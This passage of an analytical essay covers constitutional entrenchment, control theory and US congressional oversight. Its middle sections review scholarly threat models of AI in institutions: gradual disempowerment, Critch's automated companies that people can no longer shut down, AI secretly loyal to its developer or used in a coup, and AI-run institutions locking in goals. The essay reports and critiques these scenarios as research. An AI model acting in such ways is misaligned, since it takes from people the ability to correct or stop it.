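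Suber warned players who wanted a computer to do the game's bookkeeping that the program must be as easy to change as the rules. Otherwise it would slow the game down, and the programmer would make decisions that belong to the players. Online organisations that vote on their own code face the same problem. Software also weakens the check that acceptance provides, because officials can stop applying a rule that nobody accepts any longer, but a program keeps applying it until somebody changes the code. This is part of the concern about very long-lasting AI institutions.

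### Entrenchment and the two-step escape

Entrenchment means making a rule harder to change than ordinary rules, or impossible to change. Article V entrenches the whole US Constitution. Two-thirds of both houses of Congress, or a convention requested by two-thirds of the state legislatures, can propose an amendment, which three-quarters of the states (38 of 50) must then ratify. Any 13 states can therefore block an amendment, and the 13 least populous have less than 5 percent of the population. Article V also gives extra protection to each state's equal vote in the Senate, which a state can't lose without its own consent.

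A two-thirds majority in both chambers can amend most of Germany's Basic Law of 1949. However, Article 79(3) forbids any amendment that affects the country's division into states, the states' part in legislation, or the principles in Articles 1 and 20, which include human dignity and democracy.

However, Article 79(3) does not list itself among the things it protects. Suppose a government with a two-thirds majority in both chambers wants to abolish the German states. It could first pass an amendment repealing Article 79(3), which would leave the states as they were. It could then pass a second amendment abolishing the states, which would no longer have any special protection. If both steps are lawful, Article 79(3) only makes the government hold an extra vote, and the same two-thirds majority is enough for both.

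The Brazilian lawyer Manoel Gonçalves Ferreira Filho defended this manoeuvre for Brazil, whose constitution has a similar clause. He argued that the founders would have protected the clause itself if they had wanted to, as the constitution of the German state of Hesse does. Da Silva replies that a parliament amends the constitution with a power that the founders gave it, and nobody can enlarge a power that someone else has granted them. For example, a president cannot extend his own powers merely because the constitution does not forbid it.

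Da Silva accepts that his argument applies to every change to an amendment rule, even one that makes amendment harder, and that each such change breaks the chain of legal authority and begins a new constitution. By that standard, 47 American states have broken with their constitutions, though most did not see the change that way. He also grants that a parliament might pass such a change and the courts might apply it. He and Suber therefore expect much the same thing to happen and disagree mainly about whether to call it lawful.

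The British judges in the hunting case considered a more alarming version. The 1911 Act does not allow the Commons alone to extend the life of a Parliament beyond five years, but the Commons might be able to delete this exception first and then postpone the election. Lord Bingham thought it could, since nothing in the Act protects the exception. Lord Nicholls thought the Act must also forbid this two-step route, because otherwise the Commons could too easily evade the ban. Lord Hope and Lord Carswell agreed with Lord Nicholls, while others left the question open.

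Lord Nicholls's answer is more sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with the traditional doctrine that Parliament can make or repeal any law. *The definition of Parliament after Jackson* criticises the judges on his side for not fully explaining how the two are compatible. In 2000, a Royal Commission had already suggested closing the loophole by adding a few words to stop the Commons from using the Act to amend the Act itself, but the government left it unchanged.

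India's Supreme Court has ruled on an attempt to remove the limits on constitutional amendment. India's constitution has no list of unamendable rules, but in *Kesavananda Bharati* (1973) the court held by seven votes to six that Parliament may not destroy the constitution's "basic structure". In 1976 Parliament amended the amendment rule to declare its own amending power unlimited and to stop courts from reviewing amendments. The court struck this down in *Minerva Mills* (1980), reasoning that a limited amending power is itself part of the basic structure. The ruling prevents Parliament from first removing the limit and then changing what it protected, but it also gives judges the final say over what elected politicians may change.

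A less drastic remedy is to write a clause that protects itself from change, but Suber (1999) argues in *Self-Reference in Law* that courts typically let people change such clauses anyway. He concludes that the people's power has only one irrevocable limit, which is that they cannot irrevocably limit it in any other way. This is probably too strong as a prediction, since a clause can last for generations if judges and officials want it to, but it is a good reason not to rely on the wording alone. According to da Silva, even Germany's Constitutional Court once cast doubt on the permanence of the principles in Article 79(3), in a five-to-three decision that almost all German lawyers rejected.

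### Easy or hard to amend?

Making rules harder to amend helps protect them from capture, but it also makes mistakes harder to correct. In a committee of 100 members where a rule change needs T votes, any T members can rewrite the rules and any 101 − T can block a change. Each vote added to the threshold therefore means that a group needs one more member to capture the rules and one fewer to block a correction. Blocking one takes 50 members when the threshold is 51, 34 when it is 67, and only 11 when it is 90.

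A high threshold for changing rules protects bad rules as well as good ones. It therefore makes most sense for rules that keep later correction possible, such as the requirement to hold elections, and least sense for details such as whether claimants must show a payslip. Many constitutions also impose a delay, for example by requiring a second vote after the next election. A group that wants to capture the rules must then win both votes, but anyone who wants to correct a mistake has to wait just as long.

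### Having enough responses

Even if rules are easy to amend and nobody has captured the amendment process, overseers need a suitable correction for each problem. Ashby's law of requisite variety limits what they can achieve with a given number of responses.

A dial has six positions, numbered 0 to 5. A disturbance turns it forward from 0 by anything from 0 to 5 clicks, and a controller who can see the dial tries to bring it back to 0. If the controller can only leave it alone or turn it back by one click, the controller can limit the final position to 0, 2 or 4. If the controller can also turn it back by two clicks, the final position can be limited to 0 or 3. The controller needs six options, including leaving the dial alone, to return it to 0 every time.

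Suppose that any two disturbances lead to different outcomes when the controller responds to both in the same way. The number of possible outcomes is then at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of available responses. An institution can therefore improve control by adding responses, such as by giving caseworkers more discretion, or by reducing the variety of cases it receives, such as by using a standard claim form. Entrenching a rule removes responses, because overseers can no longer make any correction that the rule forbids.

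The law is a theorem, but its assumption often fails in institutions. A single response, such as reopening the file, can fix many kinds of error, so the benefits office may need far fewer responses than it has types of problem. The law also sets only a minimum, so an overseer with plenty of responses can still choose the wrong one, or the right one too late.

### Acting on old information

Chin and colleagues include badly timed interventions among the ways a control loop can fail. A simple equation shows how much damage they can do. Let x(t) be the benefits office's error in period t, where 100 means that it refuses 100 claims too many and −100 means that it approves 100 too many. In each period the minister adjusts the rules to remove a fraction k of the error reported to her, but the report is d periods old:

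x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t−d)

Suppose the first error, of 100 claims, appears in period 0, and the minister sets k at 0.8. The table shows the error in each period, rounded to whole claims.

| Period | Fresh information | One period late | Two periods late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 4 | 20 | 100 |
| 3 | 1 | −60 | 20 |
| 4 | 0 | −76 | −60 |
| 5 | 0 | −28 | −140 |
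| 6 | 0 | 33 | −156 |
| 7 | 0 | 55 | −108 |
| 8 | 0 | 29 | 4 |
| 9 | 0 | −15 | 129 |
| 10 | 0 | −38 | 215 |

When the minister's information is current, the error almost disappears within three periods. When her information is one period old, she keeps correcting an error she has already mostly removed, so the office swings between too strict and too lenient, but the swings shrink. When it is two periods old, the swings grow, and by period 10 her corrections have made the error more than twice its original size.

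With fresh information, each period multiplies the error by 1 − k, so the error dies away as long as k is between 0 and 2. With a delay of one period, solutions in which each period multiplies the error by some number r must satisfy r² − r + k = 0. When k is between 0 and 1/4, the error dies away without oscillating. When k is above 1/4, the two values of r are complex numbers of size √k, so the error oscillates and the swings change by a factor of √k each period. They shrink only if k is below 1. At k = 0.8 they shrink by about 11 percent per period.

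For a delay of d periods, k must stay below 2 sin(π/(4d + 2)). The limit is 2 with no delay, 1 with a delay of one period and about 0.62 with a delay of two, which is why 0.8 fails in the last column. If the minister changed the rules every week using figures that were 52 weeks old, k would have to stay below about 0.03.

Such caution leaves a large error in place if the office is also drifting. Suppose that every week, staff habits raise the error by three wrongful refusals a week. The error stops growing when the weekly correction, k times the error, equals this drift, so it settles at 3/k. With fresh information and k = 0.8, that is about 4. With year-old information and k below 0.03, it is above 100. Giving the minister the power to make bigger corrections would not help, because she could not use it safely until the information arrived sooner.

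The equation shows that late information can make a well-meant correction harmful, even without bad faith or a captured rule, but it doesn't show how often this happens. Real institutions are not linear. The benefits office cannot refuse more claims than it receives, so its swings would eventually stop growing. Its staff might also ignore an order they could see was out of date.

Overseers can learn as well. The minister in the equation forgets her earlier orders, but a competent minister would remember them. With a delay of two periods, she would receive a report of 100 in period 3 but remember that she had just removed 80. She would therefore correct only the remaining error of 20, and the sequence would run 100, 100, 100, 20, 4. This works only if she knows what her last order did and nothing else has changed since. How often real overseers know that much is an empirical question.

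## What happens to control when AI replaces officials and workers

In the theories described so far, the people who run an institution depend on the people who work in it, as Weber's politician depends on his officials. This dependence allows institutions to drift, but it also limits what the people at the top can do to everyone else. AI that did the work of officials, soldiers and employees would remove much of this dependence. Some writers fear that everyone would then lose control of institutions, while others fear that a few people would have too much control over them.

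### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose their influence over governments and economies even if no AI system rebelled and AI never made a sudden leap in ability. Their argument has six steps:

1. Governments, markets and cultures mostly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees this.
2. They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because they need people's labour, taxes and cooperation.
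3. If AI does the work instead, this need fades, and institutions may drift away from what people want.
4. Some incentives already reward outcomes that are bad for people, and AI may follow them more effectively than people do.
5. Governments, markets and cultures influence one another, so trouble in one spreads to the others.
6. If enough of them fail together, people can no longer command resources or influence events, perhaps permanently.

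Kulveit and colleagues think the need for people in step 2 is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it. A state taxes its citizens' work, recruits them as soldiers and officials, and relies on most of them to obey the law voluntarily. Charles Tilly argued in 1990 that this dependence pushed states towards more inclusive institutions. A government that wanted skilled workers and willing soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs people to staff the police, and has to avoid harming too many of their relatives.

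The "rentier state", which lives largely on oil or similar income, is the closest existing example of a state that can do without its people. It can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite without taxing citizens much, and citizens who pay little tax tend to take less part in politics. Suppose a government raises 100 billion dollars a year, 80 billion of it from taxes on wages. Closing universities that produce opposition leaders might shrink wages by a tenth, which would cost the government 8 billion. If taxes on AI companies later supply 90 billion and wage taxes only 10 billion, closing the universities would cost it 1 billion.

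Oil states are decent evidence that this mechanism exists, but they don't show how strong it is. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has stayed one, though it still taxes wages and needs Norwegians to staff its ministries and army. Pensioners fit Kulveit and colleagues' argument less well. Few of them work or serve in the army, yet many governments treat them very carefully because they vote. Votes can evidently protect people whose labour the state does not need, at least while humans count the votes and enforce court rulings.

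Governments would have good reasons to automate anyway, since AI could be cheaper than staff and rival states might be using it. Kulveit and colleagues add that an AI system that stays under control does not build its own power base, take bribes or object on principle. At first, crime might fall and services might get quicker. Elections could continue while ministers increasingly asked AI systems which laws to pass and what existing laws meant. A parliamentary committee can question an official about a decision, but it might need a second AI system to make sense of decisions made by an AI.

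But voters would have AI too. An assistant could read the whole budget, notice that school spending had fallen for three years and explain which candidates had voted for the cuts. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, suggest that advanced AI could help reduce voter apathy and inform citizens about what their representatives do. With honest and capable advisers, people might see their influence fading and vote to protect it.

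Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on one institution to correct another can just shift the burden. If wages collapse, people expect the state to support them, and if the state neglects them, they expect voters and public opinion to correct it. But replacing people with AI weakens each of these safeguards. Protests matter less to a state that does not need the protesters, and people may form their opinions with the help of AI companies' products. Institutions can also make each other worse. For decades, the tobacco industry used its money to influence government policy and public attitudes to smoking.

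This argument is a good answer to people who expect the state to rescue workers but don't ask what would keep it responsive. But it doesn't show that every institution must fail. A country that entrenched its citizens' incomes and voting rights while it still needed their work would be in a much better position than one that waited.

The paper is weaker on technical alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to do what its designers or users intend. Kulveit and colleagues say that solving this problem would not be enough, but they don't really show why. If every AI system did what some person wanted, somebody would still be in charge, and the problem would be that too few people had control. If nobody was in charge, some AI systems must have stopped doing what anyone wanted, which sounds like an alignment failure. The best answer to this objection is that many AI systems, each obedient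 to its owner, could together produce a result that no owner wants.

### Competition that no single company can stop

The AI researcher Andrew Critch had already described something like this in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In his story, management software becomes so good that managers let it run their staff directly. Companies that keep human managers fall behind, so nearly all of them automate. The automated companies trade with one another too fast for banks to keep up, and switch to digital currencies that leave regulators no paper trail. They sell people many cheap goods, so it is hard to prove in court that they have harmed anyone. By the time people agree that the companies are not acting in humanity's long-term interest, people depend on the companies too much to shut them down. The companies eventually use up farmland,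 water and oxygen that people need and machines do not.

Critch then changes the details. In one version, AI replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In another, banks automate too and regulators demand fuller reports, but the companies favour countries with looser rules, and stricter countries relax their rules or fall behind. Every version ends the same way. Critch calls this a "robust agent-agnostic process", one that tends to reach the same result whoever carries out each step. Friends walking to a restaurant are a harmless example. If one wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it hardly matters who walks in front.

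Suppose two rival companies each earn 10 million dollars a year while people review their software's decisions. If one drops the review, it earns 14 million and the other earns 4 million. If both drop it, each earns 7 million. Each company earns more without the review whatever the other does, so both drop it and earn less than if both had kept it. If a more careful chief executive then restored the review at one company, that company would lose 3 million dollars a year and the other would still have no financial reason to follow. A law requiring both companies to keep the review would solve the problem.

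A process like this can be a runaway even if each board fully controls its own company. Critch therefore thinks that aligning or shutting down one company's AI may achieve little, and that reducing the competitive pressure on all the companies may be easier.

The ending of Critch's story depends largely on misaligned AI, because competition alone would not produce it. The economy comes to serve purposes that no shareholder supports because the companies' real objectives are "large and opaque networks of parameters" left over from training. A fully automated company could trade with the others, produce as efficiently as any of them and still spend its profits as its shareholders wished. If every company did this, it is hard to see when the economy would start to serve purposes that no shareholder supports.

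Competition between well-aligned companies could still cause pollution and other serious harms that fall mostly on outsiders. Governments have sometimes stopped this kind of harm. In 1987 they agreed to limit the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, although it helped that manufacturers could develop substitutes. Critch accepts that some self-sustaining processes are good and that competition has sometimes raised safety standards. He wrote every version of his story to end the same way, so the versions illustrate a robust process but don't show that a real one exists.

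### Officials who refuse, leak or delay

A small group that wants to seize power has always needed many other people to cooperate. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and clerks can refuse to process an illegal order. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in 2025 that AI could remove this obstacle if AI systems did these jobs and obeyed only the head of government. They also warned that a developer could secretly make AI systems loyal to itself before an army or ministry bought them, and that a few people might gain sole access to the most capable systems.

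AI could weaken this check without replacing any officials. Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, describes civil servants as a neglected source of democratic resilience. They can resist abuses of power because politicians cannot perfectly observe what they want or do. But states are collecting more data on their officials, and AI can combine records once held in separate systems. Illiberal leaders can therefore find and punish far more of the officials they consider disloyal.

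Suppose an illegal plan needs the help of 50 officials, and each has a 5 percent chance of refusing or leaking it. The chance that all 50 go along is 0.95 to the power of 50, or about 8 percent. If AI that always complies replaces 45 of them, the chance of full cooperation rises to about 77 percent. If all 50 keep their jobs but surveillance cuts each one's chance of resisting to 1 percent, it rises to about 60 percent. These figures are only illustrative because they treat the officials' decisions as independent, when in practice one resignation can encourage others and a public dismissal can silence a whole department.

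The same officials can also obstruct a government that voters have just elected. A caseworker might deliberately lose a file to protect a claimant from an illegal order, or because he thinks the new minister is too generous. When Weber complained about officials who kept secrets from parliament, he was partly objecting to this freedom. An AI system that applied every lawful instruction promptly would remove one source of drift.

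There is still a good case for keeping some of this friction. An elected government that is obstructed can dismiss officials, change the law or complain in public, and often loses only months. If a government has stopped holding elections, the public may have no comparable remedy.

AI systems could also refuse orders. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar proposed building them to follow the law and to decline to help with a coup. But someone has to decide which orders are illegal. Even the justices in *Slaughter* disagreed about whether the dismissal was lawful, and an AI system that had to process it before the ruling would have had to decide that question itself. Human clerks face the same problem, but they may reach different answers, while copies of one program will probably all reach the same one.

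A leader who used AI to seize power would be taking a risk too. If the AI turned out to have aims different from the leader's, there would be few people left to help restrain it.

### Procedures that the next government can exploit

A leader may be able to weaken democracy without a coup, because many of the steps that weaken it are formally legal. McCubbins, Noll and Weingast recommended administrative procedures as a restraint on agencies, but a new government inherits these procedures along with the agency. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson 2026) uses a formal model to show how this inheritance could make AI in government dangerous even if the government that introduced it meant well.

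The model has three stages. First, the state sets its safeguards, such as limits on access to the review system and courts that can quickly reverse a bad decision. Next, a legislature or agency decides how much work to route through AI and how far to standardise the checks on it. The legislature or agency wants the savings but also cares about what a later government might do. Finally, a new executive takes over. There is a fixed probability that the new executive is an autocrat rather than a democrat. An autocrat can break the rules openly or look for harmful actions that the rules seem to allow.

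AI gives uncertain answers, which are hard to defend in court, so an agency has to standardise them with fixed thresholds, written reasons and a verdict of "pass" or "flag". It needs to standardise more as it uses AI more widely, because its staff can recheck only so many cases by hand. Standardisation makes it easier for auditors to spot violations, but insiders can also learn what gets through.

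Suppose the benefits office has a system like this, and a new minister wants to cut off claimants in districts that voted against her party. A rule that named the districts would fail the review. She could instead submit a rule about missing paperwork, see why the system flags it, reword it and try again. If each draft has a 2 percent chance of passing, having the effect she wants and lasting long enough to matter, five drafts give her about a 10 percent chance and fifty give her 64 percent. In the old office she would have needed many caseworkers to help, and any of them might have refused or talked to a journalist. Peterson accepts that people are not a perfect safeguard, since a leader can also look for a pliable official.

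The main version of the model combines the two kinds of abuse as follows:

F = 1 − (1 − A)·e^(−μ), where μ = μ₀ + ηxs

F is the chance that an autocrat destroys the effective limits on his power, and A is the chance that he succeeds through open abuse. The term e^(−μ) is the chance that no abuse within the rules succeeds. The amount of work that goes through AI is x, and the degree of standardisation, from 0 to 1, is s. The number η measures how easily insiders can exploit the system, and μ₀ covers weaknesses that exist without it. Safeguards can reduce A, η and μ₀.

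More standardisation lowers A, because good records make open violations easier to prove and reverse, but it raises μ. The table shows an invented case in which half the work goes through AI (x = 0.5), with η = 1, μ₀ = 0.05 and A = 0.5(1 − s)².

| Standardisation (s) | Open abuse succeeds | Abuse within the rules succeeds | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% | 52% |
| 0.25 | 28% | 16% | 40% |
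| 0.5 | 13% | 26% | 35% |
| 0.75 | 3% | 35% | 37% |
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 42% |

Standardisation helps a lot at first, when it mainly prevents open abuse. The total risk is lowest when s is about 0.55, and further standardisation raises it. If better safeguards halve η, the lowest risk falls from 35 to 24 percent, and the office can standardise up to about s = 0.76 before the risk starts to rise.

The model also implies a limit on the share of work an office can send through AI. With the same numbers and s = 0.5, that share can be at most about 35 percent if the chance of abuse within the rules is to stay below 20 percent. Peterson shows that pressure to cut costs can push an agency past its limit if the safeguards don't change. A later democratic government may then undo only part of the change, because rebuilding the system is expensive and the last few improvements bring little benefit.

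To reduce the risk, Peterson would keep the records that let outsiders inspect decisions but make it harder for insiders to test drafts against the system. A state could limit how many drafts a minister may submit, keep the reviewers independent of those who carry out the policy, and give courts enough staff to reverse abuses quickly. These measures would also make the system less convenient for honest ministers.

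The turning point depends on the assumptions that standardisation makes the rules easier to exploit and that each further step does less to prevent open abuse. Peterson accepts that the turning point can disappear if standardisation removes contested cases fast enough. The chance of getting an autocrat is also fixed in the model. If better public services made voters less likely to elect one, automation could lower the overall risk even while it made a bad successor more dangerous. The model explains well how auditing could backfire, but it can't be used to determine how much standardisation would be too much in a real agency.

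### Institutions that never change

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, worry about too much stability. They argue that AI could keep an institution pursuing fixed goals for millions of years, even if people came to want something else. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They claim that such an institution would be feasible but don't argue that anyone is likely to build it.

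Past regimes failed to last for several reasons. Some lost wars, as Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" did after 12 years. Others changed when a ruler died. The pharaoh Akhenaten named one monument "Sturdy are the Monuments of the Sun Disc Forever", but after his death Egyptians returned to their old gods and demolished many of his monuments. New technology can also change people's values, and soldiers or officials can rebel.

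A world government would have no foreign enemies, AI systems would not age, and aligned ones would not rebel. Ageing may matter least of the three. An analysis by Anders Sandberg, which Finnveden and colleagues cite, found that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer without ageing.

An AI-run institution would also need to remember its goals. It could do this by keeping many copies and going with the majority. Suppose each copy has a 1 percent chance of a particular error. With three copies, the majority is wrong about 3 times in 10,000, and with five copies, about once in 100,000. This works only if the errors are independent. A flaw in the original design would appear in every copy, and a persuasive new argument might change all of them in the same way.

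Storing a goal perfectly would not settle how to apply it to a new situation, such as what "preserving democracy" requires after an unforeseen invention. Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing AI minds that understand the original purpose and starting fresh copies whenever a hard case comes up. Several copies could consider the evidence in different orders and compare their conclusions. Copies that had learned less on the job could supervise AI systems that had learned a lot. An extremely cautious institution could even halt technological progress and forbid philosophical inquiry to keep its views from changing.

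Suber relied on people's ability to stop accepting a rule as a safeguard. That safeguard would be lost if AI systems held all the offices and would never stop accepting the rule, because the public's refusal might then make no difference.

Finnveden and colleagues are confident that an institution could preserve its goals and that a dominant institution could defend itself. They are less confident that AI systems would stay faithful to these goals, but write that they "don't know any particular, credible objections to total stability". Not knowing of objections is weak support for a claim about stability over millions of years, especially since nobody has solved alignment. The institution would also need the backing of most of the world's economic and military powers. But lock-in, a situation that is practically impossible to reverse for a very long time, would be bad even if it lasted only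 a few centuries.

Finnveden and colleagues think it could be good to have an institution that can be changed only through a few approved processes, such as democratic voting. This would be much stronger entrenchment than Germany's Article 79(3), because no majority could use the two-step escape. But building it might require much of the same technology as a permanent dictatorship, so much would depend on who controlled that technology while the institution was being set up.

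### The narrow corridor and what researchers can test now

Bullock and colleagues worry about states that are too strong or too weak. They use Acemoglu and Robinson's idea of the "narrow corridor", which Runciman also borrowed. The corridor lies between the "despotic Leviathan", a state that can crush society, and the "absent Leviathan", a state too weak to keep order or protect anyone's rights. A society stays free only while state power and social power roughly balance.

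AI could upset this balance in either direction. Governments could use it to monitor everyone in real time, but companies and private groups could use it to overwhelm the state. Technology has shifted the balance before. Bullock and colleagues cite van Noort's argument that factory jobs made mass protest more likely and more expensive to suppress, which favoured democracy. This supports Kulveit and colleagues' worry, because workers who have been replaced by AI can no longer strike.

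The corridor idea is useful because it shows that keeping AI out of government has its own dangers. A regulator with only human staff might be unable to keep up with a company that has thousands of AI agents. Bullock and colleagues therefore recommend institutions that use AI but keep meaningful human oversight. They also mention a fraud-detection system that correctly identified fake companies for a tax department. The department had no clear process for following up and often acted late or inconsistently, so its control loop failed after detection. The main weakness of the corridor idea is that nobody has a good way to measure the corridor, so people can use the idea to explain almost any outcome after the event.

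Researchers can already test several premises of these arguments. Peterson makes the most specific predictions. One is that, after a change of government, agencies with more automation and more standardised checks will carry out a larger share of contested actions that still pass review. Peterson also expects these agencies' records to show officials rewording proposals until they pass, and expects automation that began in a crisis to shrink only partly once the crisis is over.

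If Nagawa is right, officials should refuse orders and leak less often where governments have combined their staff data, although fewer leaks could also mean fewer abuses. Economists can check whether companies that keep human review lose business to those that drop it, and whether countries relax their rules when their rivals do. Experimenters can give AI systems orders that conscientious officials would refuse, and see whether copies of the same system respond the same way.

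The central premise of gradual disempowerment is harder to test because people still do most of the work. Researchers can check whether governments that get more of their revenue from taxes on wages treat citizens differently. But Kulveit and colleagues note that labour's share of American GDP has stayed at around 60 percent for over a century, so data from that period cannot show what happens when it falls towards zero. Nobody can test a claim about a million years of stability either, but testing whether AI systems keep the same goals through months of work and repeated retraining would be informative.

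## Statistical studies of oversight and rule growth

Researchers have much better data on human institutions than on automated ones, and most of it comes from the US federal government. They have used it to study whether agencies behave better after Congress questions them, whether agencies survive when politicians want to end them, and whether the number of rules grows without limit.

### Hearings about improper payments

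In fiscal year 2022, US federal agencies made about $247 billion in improper payments, meaning payments they should not have made at all or made in the wrong amount. Examples include unemployment benefits paid to fraudsters and tax refunds sent without checking the paperwork. Members of both parties want fewer of them, and Congress has passed five laws on the subject and held about 80 hearings since 2000.

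Ban and Hill (2025), in *Efficacy of Congressional Oversight*, used this agreement to measure what hearings achieve. Agencies have to check a sample of the previous year's payments, which gives an improper payment rate that researchers can compare across agencies and years. Ban and Hill collected these rates for 2000 to 2021 and noted when each agency had to testify about them. They then compared the change in an agency's rate after a hearing with the change at agencies that Congress did not call. They controlled for permanent differences between agencies and for anything that affected every agency in the same year, such as a new law.

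In the years after a hearing, the improper payment rate fell by about 0.1 percentage points a year for agencies and about 0.17 for individual programmes within them. Both declines are small compared with the average programme's rate, which rose from 4.0 percent in 2005 to 5.9 percent in 2021. Ban and Hill give the example of a highway programme that spent $49 billion in 2021, $697 million of it improperly. A fall of 0.2 points would save $99 million and leave about $598 million in improper payments.

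This example may understate the effect, because it counts only one year of improvement. If the programme's rate fell by 0.17 points every year for five years, the saving would reach about $417 million a year. When Ban and Hill assumed instead that a hearing lowers the rate once and permanently, they estimated a drop of 1.5 points, a quarter of the 2021 average. But they found no clear effect with a newer method that avoids comparing agencies with others that have already had a hearing. The true effect on agencies that testify could therefore be close to zero or fairly large. Ban and Hill have stronger evidence that two decades of hearings and laws have not brought the overall rate down.

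In the year of the hearing itself, the rate seemed to rise by about 0.6 points, although this estimate is very uncertain. Ban and Hill suspect that officials who have just faced a committee look harder for errors and find more. If so, a higher rate may be the first sign that a hearing has worked.

The problem has lasted even though the veto holders agree, so the drift model, in which an agency exploits disagreement between them, cannot explain it. Limited agency capacity is a more likely explanation. The Treasury's rate is above 20 percent, largely because the tax authority struggles to confirm who qualifies for a tax credit for low-paid workers. A hearing can show that Congress cares about this, but it does not give the tax authority the information it needs to confirm eligibility.

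The measure also leaves out people whom an agency wrongly paid nothing, because auditors draw their samples from payments the agency has made. The imaginary benefits office could therefore improve its score by refusing every doubtful claim.

### Do problems come back after a hearing?

In the summer of 2000, Americans learned that faulty Firestone tires had caused more than a hundred deaths. Congress gave the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, until mid-2002 to set up a system for analysing accident claims. The agency fell behind, and a House subcommittee criticised it at a hearing in February 2002. Nine months later, the agency had completed the first phase.

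The hearing seems less effective when compared with how the agency handled its other problems at the time. Legislators at the hearing also complained about an overdue rule on tire-pressure warnings. NHTSA then issued a weak rule, a court struck it down, and in September 2004 the agency was still working on a replacement. NHTSA did fix its inconsistent decisions on recalls, although nobody in Congress had complained about them.

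In *Congress in the Administrative State*, Feinstein (2017) uses this episode to show why a study of hearings needs a comparison group. He compiled 14,431 "infractions" from 1991 to 2012, defined as criticisms of agencies in reports by their inspectors general, lists of management problems from Congress's audit office, and editorials in the *New York Times* and *Wall Street Journal*. Of these, 5,202 led to a hearing within a year. Feinstein paired each one with an infraction that did not but that involved the same type of problem in the same two-year Congress. He also matched the pairs as closely as possible on nine other features, including press attention and the political views of the agency and the committee.

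Infractions that led to a hearing had a 33.3 percent chance of recurring in the following year, compared with 40.9 percent for the others, a difference of 7.6 percentage points, or 18.5 percent in relative terms. Hearings dealt with about 236 infractions a year, so a reduction of 7.6 percentage points would prevent about 18 recurrences a year. Feinstein writes that hearings prevent 47, which looks too high.

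The result is weaker for politically charged subjects, such as whether an agency is too lenient with the companies it regulates. The estimated fall was 14.6 percent for these subjects, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect. This is a serious gap in the evidence because, in theory, agencies should drift most when there is disagreement over policy.

Feinstein's measure of recurrence is also rough. It counts an infraction as recurring if the same agency is criticized the following year in the same subject category, of which there are 42. A new problem with a different contractor could therefore count as the return of an old one. The measure also treats a problem as solved if everyone stops writing about it, though an inspector might drop a subject because Congress has taken it up.

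The two studies may reach different results because they examine different problems. Many of Feinstein's infractions are things an agency knows how to fix, such as a missed deadline, while improper payments have many causes and often depend on information the agency lacks. Public criticism may well work better on the infractions than on improper payments.

Feinstein also examined which infractions lead to hearings. Committees whose views were close to those of their chamber were more likely to hold them. A hearing was about 10.6 percent more likely when the gap between their views was at the 25th percentile than when it was at the 75th. A committee can question an agency, but only the full Congress can punish it with a new law. Feinstein's explanation is that a committee with unusual views has reason to avoid a hearing, because it might prompt Congress to pass a law that the committee would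 like even less than the agency's current behaviour. A problem can therefore go without a hearing even though the committee knows about it and most of Congress would want one.

### More committees, less influence

Feinstein proposes giving several committees authority over the same agency, so that one reluctant committee cannot prevent a hearing. The Department of Homeland Security is an extreme example of this arrangement, with 108 committees and subcommittees overseeing it. The 9/11 Commission had asked Congress to create just one such committee in each chamber.

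Clinton, Lewis and Selin (2014), in *Influencing the Bureaucracy*, found evidence that extra committees weaken Congress. In 2007 and 2008 they surveyed 6,690 federal executives, and 2,225 (33 percent) responded at least in part. The executives rated how much influence the White House and congressional committees had over their agency's policy. They also estimated how many committees actively oversaw the agency, choosing from ranges such as "1–2" and "3–4". Clinton and colleagues subtracted each executive's rating of the committees from the rating of the White House, giving a score from −4 (Congress dominates) to +4 (the White House dominates).

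Comparing agencies, they found that moving up one range, from 1–2 committees to 3–4, was associated with a shift of 0.22 points towards the White House, or nearly a third of a standard deviation (a measure of how much the scores typically vary). Among executives in the same agency, the shift was only 0.07 to 0.09 points, or about a tenth of a standard deviation. The smaller estimates are probably the better guide because differences between agencies cannot affect them.

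A president can give an agency a single instruction, while ten committees may disagree or each leave the work to the others. Committees may also gather around agencies that the president already dominates. Clinton and colleagues found little sign of this, since executives who said White House involvement was growing did not report more committees. But the survey measures what executives believe, and it covers only one period, when a Republican president faced a Democratic Congress.

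Feinstein's proposal could therefore produce more hearings and still leave Congress with less influence. A similar problem would arise at the benefits office if five committees questioned its staff every month and each asked for something different. The staff would spend more time answering questions, but they could choose which committee to please.

### Why these studies cannot settle the matter

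Congress does not choose agencies for hearings at random, which could make hearings look more or less effective than they are. Suppose an agency's true rate of improper payments is always 6 percent, but its yearly samples give estimates from 5 to 7 percent. If a committee calls the agency in after a 7 percent estimate, the next one will probably be lower even if officials ignore the hearing. Ban and Hill found that earlier changes in an agency's rate did not predict hearings, which makes this bias less likely in their data. Committees may also prefer to hold hearings on stubborn problems, which would make a useful hearing look ineffective. Feinstein could match infractions on press coverage, but not on how hard they were to fix or how much they mattered to a party's donors.

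A committee could get much better evidence by finding 40 agencies with similar problems and drawing lots to decide which 20 must testify. Studies like this are very rare. *Bureaucratic Politics* (Brierley, Lowande and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 133 articles on bureaucracy from three leading political science journals, published between 2000 and 2022. Only 6 percent of the 64 articles about the United States used an experiment. Most experiments on American officials test how people such as election or housing officers treat the public, so they provide little evidence about how agencies respond to Congress.

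Even a lottery would measure only the extra effect of holding a hearing. All 40 agencies would know that Congress could call them in, and that threat may already make them comply. If the threat worked perfectly, Congress would hardly need hearings, and a study of hearings would have nothing to measure. Conversely, Congress may hold a burst of hearings because it has lost control.

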